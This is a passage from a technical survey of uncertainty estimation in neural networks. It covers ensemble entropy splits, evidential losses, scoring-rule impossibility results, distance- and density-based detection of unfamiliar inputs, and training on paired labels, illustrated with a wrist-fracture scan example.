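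The last term is the same mutual information as in the coin example, with the choice of member in place of $\theta$. Because a divergence is never negative, disagreement can only add to the total. For a Bayesian or evidential network, the averages are over the second-order distribution instead of the members.

| Two members' probabilities of a fracture | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Usual reading |
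|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | Epistemic uncertainty |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | Genuine ambiguity |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | Knowledge |

These readings would be sound if one member were right and nobody knew which. Mutual information would then be the expected divergence of $\bar p$ from the truth. But all the members may be wrong. If specialists are evenly divided on the first scan, the average of 50% has no error, despite the members' disagreement. If the second row is scan B, the members share an error of 0.693, which is counted entirely as ambiguity in the split.

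The third row could be an obvious break or a shortcut that both members learned, as in the earlier ensemble experiments. An exact posterior would not help. In the earlier comparison, the network that combined marker and bone had an average loss of 0.025 at the hospital, and the network that used only the bone had 0.135. If both start out equally plausible, 100 typical hospital scans favour the combined network by a factor of about $e^{11}$, or 60,000. A Bayesian network that followed Bayes' rule exactly would therefore put almost all its probability on the setting that fails at the clinic.

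A small ensemble also misses part of the disagreement it should measure. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis and Xu, 2026) cites evidence that the split breaks down for finite ensembles. One reason is that the mutual information of $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$. Five members that confidently choose five different answers reach only 1.609, although the entropy of a prediction over 1,000 answers can be as high as 6.908. Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. When every bias of a coin is considered equally likely, the mutual information is 0.193, but two members drawn at random from that belief give only 0.102 on average.

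### No loss rewards an honest spread

An evidential network has to learn its spread from labels, and an ordinary classifier learns good probabilities because a proper loss is lowest at the true ones. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss does the same for a second-order distribution. Suppose a forecaster's real belief is the second-order distribution $Q$, but the forecaster may report a different one, $\hat Q$. A loss $L(\hat Q, y)$ scores the report once the label $y$ is known. The forecaster's expected loss is

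$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[L(\hat Q,y)\big] = \sum_y \bar p_y\, L(\hat Q,y),$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of $Q$. The spread of the belief has dropped out. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in 2 tosses and someone who has seen 1,000 heads in 2,000 therefore expect the same loss from any given report. Whatever the loss, the same reports are best for both people, so no loss can make honesty the only best choice for each of them.

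The main theorem of Bengs and colleagues is stronger. It states that losses in two broad groups are not even proper, so some dishonest report can have a lower expected loss than the honest one. Losses in one group favour flatter reports too much. With two possible answers, the proof for this group is simple, because some other report has a lower loss than the honest one whichever label turns up.

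The other group consists of continuous losses that fall whenever the report gives the label a higher mean probability. The theorem is too strong for this group. When there are two possible answers, the squared error of the mean, $(1-\bar p_y)^2$, satisfies the stated condition and is proper, since its expected value is lowest when the reported mean is correct. But this counterexample does not vindicate evidential training, because this loss does not depend on the spread.

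Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing data. The loss evaluates a distribution over probabilities against a label, which is a single outcome. Testing that distribution directly would require repeated draws of the true probability, which cannot exist because each scan has only one true probability. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the learner's uncertainty estimate.

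### What evidential networks learn instead

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examined the losses that evidential networks actually use. One type takes the mean of the reported distribution first and then computes the loss. The other computes the loss for every possible probability and then takes the mean. For scans whose labels are half "fracture" and half "no fracture", the two types behave as follows:

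| Reported Beta distribution | Standard deviation | Loss of the mean | Mean of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| (2, 2) | 0.224 | 0.693 | 0.833 |
| (10, 10) | 0.109 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| (1,000, 1,000) | 0.011 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The loss of the mean is the same for every row, so the spread a network learns depends on incidental details of training. The mean of the losses keeps falling as the spread narrows, so a flexible network can minimize it by reporting unlimited evidence, however few scans it was trained on. Jürgens and colleagues prove both results for classifiers in general.

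Designers therefore add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for each example, which grows as the reported distribution moves away from the uniform one. If the network is trained on the mean of the losses and is flexible enough to treat each kind of scan separately, the best report is a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + f/\lambda$ and $1 + (1-f)/\lambda$, where $f$ is the share of labels that are "fracture". At $\lambda = 0.01$ and evenly divided labels, the parameters are (51, 51) and the standard deviation is 0.049. A belief based on 100 observations would have the same spread, but the network would report it whether it had seen 2 such scans or 2,000. Jürgens and colleagues call the penalty an "uncertainty budget", whose size the designer sets through $\lambda$.

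To test the evidential networks' spread, they compared it with a reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions from an ordinary network trained many times, each time on a new sample of data. In their main simulation, the true probability of a positive label rose from 50% to 90% and fell back as the input went from 0 to 0.5. The training data contained no inputs above 0.5. They drew 100 new training sets for the reference and compared it with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

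Without a penalty, the networks that minimized the mean of the losses reported almost no spread. With a penalty, the spread was wider but still far from the reference, particularly where there were no data. Six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 gave no clear improvement. Across 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples using the loss of the mean, the reported evidence varied widely.

Their theorem about penalties is weaker than these results. It proves only that, for any source of data, there is a mismatch for some penalty strength $\lambda$ and some input, and a poorly chosen $\lambda$ is enough to produce one. The reference distribution is also an imperfect standard, and Jürgens and colleagues say it need not match the true epistemic uncertainty. If a coin always lands heads, every sample of two tosses gives an estimate of 100%, so the reference distribution has no spread, even though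 two tosses are little evidence. Similarly, new training sets from the hospital with the marker would keep producing networks that rely on the marker.

### When a model's error looks like noise

The reference distribution can also show what ensembles leave out. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) divides a network's expected error into three parts. The first is the randomness of the answers. The second is variance, which is how much predictions change when the network is retrained with different data or a different random start. The third is bias, the distance between the truth and the average prediction across those retrained networks. Bias is epistemic, since a better model or more data could remove it, but methods that measure only disagreement cannot detect it.

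Their experiment used a regression task, in which the network predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance of the noise} = x^4 .$$

On the left, for $x$ below 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves and has very little noise. On the right, the curve is smooth but the noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.81 at $x = 0.9$ compared with 0.01 at $x = 0.1$. A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly ambiguity on the right.

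A deep ensemble did the opposite on the left. Each member output a mean and a noise variance. The members failed to learn the rapid waves, partly because of the regularization that keeps networks from overfitting, and their errors were similar. The ensemble therefore estimated little epistemic uncertainty and far too much noise.

This happens because a network learns the variance of the noise from its own errors. If it predicts $\hat f(x)$ where the true curve is $f(x)$, the average squared error is the variance of the noise plus $(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2$, and training cannot separate the two terms. As an extreme example, a network that predicted a flat line through the waves would have an average squared error of about 0.5, so it would estimate the noise's standard deviation at about 0.7, even at $x = 0.05$, where the real value is 0.0025. The classification counterpart is an ensemble whose members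 all give 50% to scan B.

The second finding is that an ordinary ensemble understated the variance. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the spread of these 200 networks with that of an ordinary ensemble of ten. All members of the ordinary ensemble see the same data, so their disagreement reflects only random starts and the order of the examples. Training each member on a random resample of the data recovers some of the missing variance, but in their experiments this estimate was still too low, as were those from the other methods they tried. They recommend treating such estimates as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking for bias separately.

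### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Small simulations might exaggerate these problems, so the results on large image collections matter. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods, 18 of which ran on ImageNet. For the 12 that produce a second-order distribution, they split the entropy into two parts and ranked the images by each. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

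Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network has less experience with them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They used a different formula for splitting uncertainty, but its two parts had correlated similarly strongly with each other.

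The way softmax turns scores into probabilities probably explains part of the rest. Suppose two members' scores for a fracture differ by 2. If the scores are 1 and −1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%, the average member entropy is 0.582 and the mutual information is 0.111. If the scores are 5 and 3, the probabilities are 99% and 95%, and the entropy and mutual information drop to 0.116 and 0.009. The gap between the scores is the same, but both parts of the entropy shrink as the members approach certainty.

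The study tested networks fully trained on large datasets, where epistemic uncertainty may be small and hard to rank. But artificially increasing that uncertainty did not lower the correlations much. The result also fits the poor performance of disagreement among language models on ambiguous questions.

### Rescaling disagreement

Heiss and colleagues accept that an ensemble's disagreement may be on the wrong scale, since it depends on choices such as the dropout rate that nobody makes with disagreement in mind. Their method, JUCAL, corrects the scale after training. If $f_m$ are the scores of member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average score, the corrected prediction is

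$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature that makes every member more or less confident. The constant $c_2$ scales the members' distances from their average. JUCAL chooses the pair that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out examples.

A two-member ensemble can give two scans the same average probability of 94.5%, with both members at 94.5% on the first scan but at 99% and 90% on the second. Ordinary temperature scaling of the average gives both scans the same probability. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the first scan stays at 94.5% and the second falls to 86.4%. A larger $c_2$ lowers confidence where the members disagree and does not change it where they agree.

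On 12 text classification datasets (six collections, each in full and cut to a tenth), JUCAL reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. An ensemble of 5 with JUCAL often did better than an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling. Heiss and colleagues also found that, for the corrected ensembles of 50, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower with the full data than with a tenth of it on all six collections, while the estimate of ambiguity showed no consistent decline.

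The two quantities should behave this way, and seeing them do so is better evidence of separation than a low loss would be. The loss depends only on the average prediction. If two members give 90% and 10%, the average is 50% for every value of $c_2$, so the scan has no effect on which $c_2$ is chosen, even though raising $c_2$ from 1 to 2 increases the mutual information from 0.368 to 0.627. The correction also cannot create disagreement between members that agree. If two members both give 99% because of the marker, they stay at 99% for every value of $c_2$. Raising $c_1$ to 2 would lower them to 91%, but it would do the same to every clear break that had the same score.

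### Testing the spread against outcomes

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for whether a second-order distribution can be trusted. Ordinary calibration groups scans by their average prediction, while epistemic calibration groups them by the whole second-order distribution and requires the average to match the observed frequency within each group. Suppose the two networks in an ensemble predict 90% and 10% for each of 100 scans, of which 70 show a fracture, and both predict 50% for another 100, of which 30 do. The average prediction is 50% for all 200 scans and half of them show a fracture, so the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense. It fails the epistemic test because the observed frequency is 70% in the first group and 30% in the second.

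Hoarau proves that this condition holds exactly when, in each group, the variance of the members' predictions equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency. In the first group, the variance is 0.16 and the average squared distance is 0.20. The difference always equals the squared gap between the observed frequency and the average prediction, here $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The test therefore detects a wrong average within a group, but it cannot show whether the spread matches differences between individual scans.

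The two hospitals from the earlier argument illustrate this limit, because members that give 50% to every scan pass the test in both the ambiguous hospital and the clear-cut one. Hoarau also proves that if a model passes, its spread carries no information about the label beyond what the average contains. He presents this as complementary to the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues, since a model can be trustworthy on average within each group even if nobody can estimate its full epistemic uncertainty.

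In his experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed clearly on the test. Dropout and a variant that switches off connections did well on CIFAR-10, while random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst. Bayesian logistic regression was nearly perfect on artificial data that suited its assumptions, but on CIFAR-10 it was second worst among the methods designed for such a test. The test is harder to run on larger ensembles because the number of possible combinations of predictions grows exponentially with the number of members.

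### Ranking without separating

Many applications need an uncertainty score only to rank inputs. A hospital that sends its most doubtful scans to a specialist does not need to know why each one is doubtful, and a score can rank them well even if its values mean nothing on their own. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs well even though their spread is arbitrary.

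Mucsányi and colleagues tested such uses. They set aside the images on which each network was most uncertain and measured its accuracy on the rest, averaged over every possible share of images set aside. All but one of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1, and only a few beat an ordinary network. Most methods were also within 0.014 of the ordinary network at telling right answers from wrong ones. Evidential networks did considerably better on this task, but they classified images less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when methods were compared at similar accuracy.

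These rankings held up well on damaged ImageNet images. Accuracy fell below 25% at the worst level of damage, but the scores still identified errors almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the rankings deteriorated along with the accuracy. Blur and noise are also a milder test than a shortcut, because they tend to weaken the evidence. At the clinic with the marker, every member of an ensemble would rank healthy wrists among the safest cases, so the specialist would never see them.

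A hospital deciding which scans to label next needs more than a ranking by total doubt, which would send specialists some cases like scan A, where another label teaches the network little. For this purpose, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two unrelated scores instead of splitting one distribution. They paired the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions with the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, and the distance score was unrelated to human disagreement about the images. The distance score was also better than every other method at detecting damaged images, but they had tuned it on damage of the same grade, and it lost its lead when the damage was one grade worse.

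## Measuring how far an input lies from past experience

The training data contained only two scans like scan B. A doctor could discover this by searching the hospital's archive for similar scans, without estimating how likely a fracture is. Distance scores automate that search by comparing the features a network computes for a new input with those it computed for its training examples. These scores may provide information that the network's output doesn't, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that one of them was nearly unrelated to entropy.

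### Three scores for two scans

Suppose the wrist network's last layer has two features. In the training data, scans without a fracture centre on (−1.5, 0) and scans with one centre on (1.5, 0). Around each centre, the features vary independently and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Only the first feature, $z_1$, differs between the classes, so the network uses only that feature and gives odds of $e^{3z_1}$ for a fracture. The faint line in scan A puts it at (0, 0). The implant in scan B leaves the first feature at 0 but raises the second to 3.

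A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new scan to the closest training scans. The number of neighbours matters for B because the two earlier implant scans lie right beside it. B would look familiar if the score used only the nearest scan, but the third nearest is 1.6 away.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan lies from the nearest class centre $\mu_c$, relative to the usual spread:

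$$d(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary and whether they vary together. Scans at (3.5, 0) and (1.5, 2) are both 2 units from the fracture centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4, because the second feature normally varies half as much.

A density score is the height of a probability distribution at the new scan's position in feature space. The distribution is fitted to the training features, here with one bell curve per class.

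| Scan | Features | Probability of fracture | Distance to third-nearest scan | Mahalanobis distance | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious break | (1.5, 0) | 99% | 0.08 | 0 | −1.8 |
| A: faint line | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.10 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| B: rare implant | (0, 3) | 50% | 1.6 | 6.2 | −20.3 |

All three scores separate B from A. Scan A is not unusual, since about a third of ordinary scans lie at least 1.5 from their own class's centre. The impossibility proof by Tomov and colleagues does not rule out separating the two scans, because it covers only functions of the network's output.

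### Why softmax stays confident far from the data

The softmax output does not measure this distance, and its confidence can even rise as the distance grows. A scan at (10, 0) lies 8.5 standard deviations from the nearest centre, but the softmax gives odds of $e^{30}$ for a fracture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a large class of networks. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each.

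Multiplying an input by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and after a finite number of crossings it stays in one region. There, each score is a constant plus a multiple of $\alpha$, and the lead of the highest score grows without limit. With two answers and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, confidence rises from 62% at $\alpha = 1$ to 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. The proof covers almost every direction and requires only that no two answers have identical weights in a region. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels its effect.

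To test this, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident about them. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Such images exceed the range of valid pixel values, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real photographs. But when they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

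They also proved the opposite for networks whose scores depend on similarity to stored points. Far from all those points, every similarity approaches zero and the probabilities become equal.

### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar features

The example assumed that the implant changes the second feature. Training doesn't require the network to keep that feature, since it doesn't help classify the training scans. If the network discards it, scan B maps to the same point as scan A, and no distance score can separate them. Researchers call this feature collapse.

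Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated feature collapse with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line and placed a point far from both clusters among the features of one class. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether photographs of house numbers received higher uncertainty than CIFAR-10 images. The unconstrained network scored 0.498, no better than chance, and one that roughly preserved distances scored 0.959. The two networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. With another distance-based output layer, the unconstrained network scored 0.876.

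Collapse is most likely when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at distinguishing the dogs from the familiar classes, because training had never required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

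### Training that preserves distances

The usual remedy is to make the distance between two inputs' features roughly reflect the distance between the inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\leq\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\leq\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $f$ computes the features. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in an image from causing large changes in its features.

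Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. DUQ replaces softmax with one centre per class. The network chooses the class with the nearest centre, and a large distance from every centre signals uncertainty. To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds up the input's similarities to all the centres and uses a penalty to keep the sum's sensitivity to pixel changes close to 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for this penalty speculative, because the penalty controls only one direction of change at each input and the features could still collapse in others.

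Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) uses a different constraint, spectral normalization, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch distances. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the journal version of a 2020 paper. SNGP combines this constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the sum $x + g(x)$ changes them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$, ten such layers guarantee only a factor between about 0.001 and 58, so severe compression remains possible. No network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features can satisfy the lower bound for every pair of images.

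SNGP's last layer is a Gaussian process, whose scores become more uncertain away from the training data. Suppose a scan's score for a fracture leads by 4.5, which gives a 99% probability of fracture. If sparse data make leads of 10.5 and −1.5 equally plausible, the average probability falls to 59%. Liu and colleagues justify this lower confidence by arguing that if the truth outside the training domain could be anything, a uniform output is safest in the worst case. But a uniform output is also correct for an ambiguous scan, so SNGP's final probabilities again mix ignorance with ambiguity. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found that the approximation SNGP uses for its Gaussian process can fail with large datasets. After a million training points, its uncertainty was as low in a gap with no data as it was near the data.

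Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the two quantities apart. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained an ordinary softmax network with spectral normalization and residual connections, then fitted one bell curve per class to its features. Low density indicates thin experience. Where the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output indicates ambiguity. They tested how well several methods trained on CIFAR-10 recognized images from elsewhere:

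| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU density | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Entropy of an ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. On a harder test with ImageNet, its density measure scored only 0.594 with a standard network, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

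More recently, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods' uncertainty estimates with known correct values in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the target numbers themselves, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty for each input. SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest. Gaussian processes also generated some of the targets, which may have favoured these two methods. The task was to predict numbers from tables, where feature collapse may matter less than with images.

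### A test with four kinds of difficult image

Most of these tests measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, also tested ambiguous inputs, which they had to create. They judged only 18 of the 300 highest-entropy handwritten digits in a standard test set to be potentially ambiguous.

Weiss and colleagues' method, AmbiGuess, trains an autoencoder on two classes at a time, such as the digits 0 and 7. An autoencoder compresses each image into a few numbers, here two, and reconstructs the image from them. Extra training pushes the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them, and points in the gap produce images that combine features of both. A second network, the discriminator, estimates each class's probability at a point. For the test images, they kept only those where the two probabilities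 differed by no more than 0.25. To get varied images, they sampled more often where a small move from one point to another changed the image most.

They did this for digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images ranked the labelled class first for 53% of the ambiguous digits and in the top two for 98%. A manual review found few bad digits. The ambiguous clothing images were less realistic, because real products don't fall halfway between classes such as shoes and bags.

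The other three kinds of test image were adversarial (slightly altered to make the network misclassify them), corrupted, and invalid, such as clothing given to a digit network. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors on four network architectures. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a difficult image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. The score for digits comes first, then the score for clothing.

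| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
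| Density | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The detectors that were best at finding ambiguity did worse on the other three kinds, and those that did best on the other three were poor at finding ambiguity. The training set contained ambiguous images, so ambiguous test images were familiar, and a distance score would not be expected to flag them.

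A score of 0.17, however, is far from chance. It means the density detector rated ambiguous digits as more familiar than ordinary ones 83% of the time. The generated images may vary less than real handwriting. Whatever the cause, the detector responded to something correlated with ambiguity, so it did not measure unfamiliarity alone. The experiment also compared ambiguous and unfamiliar images only with ordinary ones, not with each other.

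### Does a distance beside an entropy separate the two?

Mukhoti and colleagues made that comparison by training networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and testing them on both digits and images of clothing. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones but took almost any value on clothing. Density separated clothing from digits but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. Together, the two scores distinguished all three kinds of input. This worked in a distance-preserving network, but in two older architectures without that constraint, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

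As the training set grew, the density at test digits rose while their entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected if density reflects experience and entropy reflects ambiguity. The two scores were also used to choose which digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, but choosing by entropy never gave more than about 50% because it selected ambiguous digits.

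This is good evidence that the pair can separate thin experience from ambiguity, but only if the network is sensitive to whatever makes an input unfamiliar. High entropy near the training data is also weaker evidence of ambiguity than DDU assumes. In the clear-cut hospital, the scans that the network could not tell apart would have high entropy and lie close to thousands of training examples, although none of these scans is ambiguous.

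Merging distance and confidence scores into one number loses the benefit of measuring both. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence and found no consistent gain in detecting unfamiliar images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested how well such scores predict a CIFAR-10 network's errors. Entropy scored 0.923 and distance from the class centres scored 0.822. Confidence and entropy together scored 0.924, but adding distance lowered this to 0.881. These results come from one network, trained once and evaluated on ordinary test images, where few errors may come from unfamiliarity.

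### Dependence on the representation

The same distance method can succeed with one network and fail with another. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation to differences in feature vector length. Scaling every vector to the same length improved detection across 44 models.

Rescaling cannot restore information that the network has discarded. To estimate how much is missing, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet images, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect score on a hard test. The Mahalanobis distance did much better when they kept only the most useful directions in the feature space. However, the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar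 image made it worse at detecting others, so users would have to know which kind to expect.

### Unfamiliar but easy, familiar but misleading

In an example from the DUQ paper, an input has two features, and the answer depends only on whether the first is positive. Both features are usually within a few units of zero, so the input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual. Its answer is still clear if the second feature is irrelevant, such as the temperature on a distant planet. If both were medical measurements, a value of 1,000 would deserve attention. The training data cannot show which case applies. Similarly, an image of a wrist with an obvious break and an unfamiliar bracelet might get a high distance score even though the network identifies the break correctly.

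In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain why finding unfamiliar inputs and finding avoidable errors require different scores. The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the new data and in the old, without using the answers. Avoidable error depends on the gap between the network's prediction and the best possible one. On CIFAR-10 images labelled by many people, uncertainty methods ranked very differently on the two tasks.

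A spurious pattern can cause the opposite problem by making an unfamiliar input look close to the training data. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where 70% of each kind appeared against its usual background. They then gave it land and water scenes without birds. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance that accepted 95% of ordinary bird pictures also accepted 69% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.8% of unrelated pictures such as house numbers. The distance did better on coloured digits, where it accepted 15% of images that had only the familiar colour, while softmax confidence accepted 43%.

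Scan C is harder to flag than an empty landscape because it shows a normal wrist and a familiar marker, and only their combination is rare. If the features recorded both the marker and the state of the bone, the scan would lie away from the bulk of both classes, and a distance score could flag it. But a network that relies on the marker may keep little information about the bone. It could then place scan C at (1.5, 0), exactly where the obvious break lies, with 99% confidence and a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

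## Learning from several labels for the same input

A second label from an independent doctor can distinguish the clear-cut hospital from the ambiguous one, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, while a distance score or a single label per scan cannot.

Each doctor labels a scan 1 for "cast" or 0 for "no cast". In the ambiguous hospital, each doctor is equally likely to give either label, whatever the other says, so the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each occur a quarter of the time. In the clear-cut hospital, two doctors who look at the same scan always agree, so half of the pairs are 00 and half are 11. Ten scans with two labels each are nearly always enough to tell the hospitals apart, because ten ambiguous scans would all get matching labels only once in 1,024 times. The doctors' agreement shows that the scans differ from one another, even if no network has yet learned to tell them apart.

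### Predicting both labels at once

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this observation into a training method. Their network outputs a probability for every pair of answers, which for ten possible answers makes a ten-by-ten table. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, applied to the pair:

$$-\ln p(y_1,y_2\mid x) = -\ln p(y_1\mid x) - \ln p(y_2\mid y_1,x)$$

The last term scores a prediction of the second label made after seeing the first. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who peeks at another person's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't know the material. The first label doesn't help predict the second in the ambiguous hospital, but it reveals the second in the clear-cut hospital.

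To get a number from this, take a group of scans that the network cannot tell apart. The true probability $p^*(y)$ of an answer may vary within the group. Two independent doctors both give answer $y$ to a particular scan with probability $p^*(y)^2$, so the share of such pairs in the whole group is the average of $p^*(y)^2$. A network that is calibrated on pairs reports this average as $p(y)\,p(y\mid y)$, where $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability that the second label is $y$ after a first label of $y$. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance of the true probabilities:

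$$\mathrm{Var}\big[p^*(y)\big] = p(y)\,\big(p(y\mid y) - p(y)\big)$$

When people use the network, nobody has to supply a first label. The program feeds the network's own answer back in as if a doctor had given it and measures how far the prediction moves. For an output of 50%, the variance can be anything from 0 to 0.25:

| Hospital | True probabilities of "cast" | $p(y)$ | $p(y\mid y)$ | Variance |
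|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% for every scan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 70% for half, 30% for half | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Clear-cut | 100% for half, 0% for half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Johnson and colleagues call a network second-order calibrated if, within every group of inputs that it treats alike, its probabilities equal the average of $p^*$ and its reported variances and covariances equal those of $p^*$. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs, because each set of calibrated pair predictions corresponds to exactly one set of second-order calibrated means and covariances. Ordinary training already tends to produce calibration when the network is flexible and has enough data, so the same training on pairs should produce the correct variances and covariances, which the losses used for evidential networks could not recover from single labels.

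### What the variance guarantees

For a network that is calibrated on pairs, the variance equals the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the true one, so at least 95% of the time the true probability lies within $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/0.05}$ of the predicted one. If the variance is 0.0005, that is 10 percentage points. If it is 0.04, as in the mixed hospital, the bound is 89 points, which is too wide to be useful, even though every true probability there is only 20 points away. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution with that variance.

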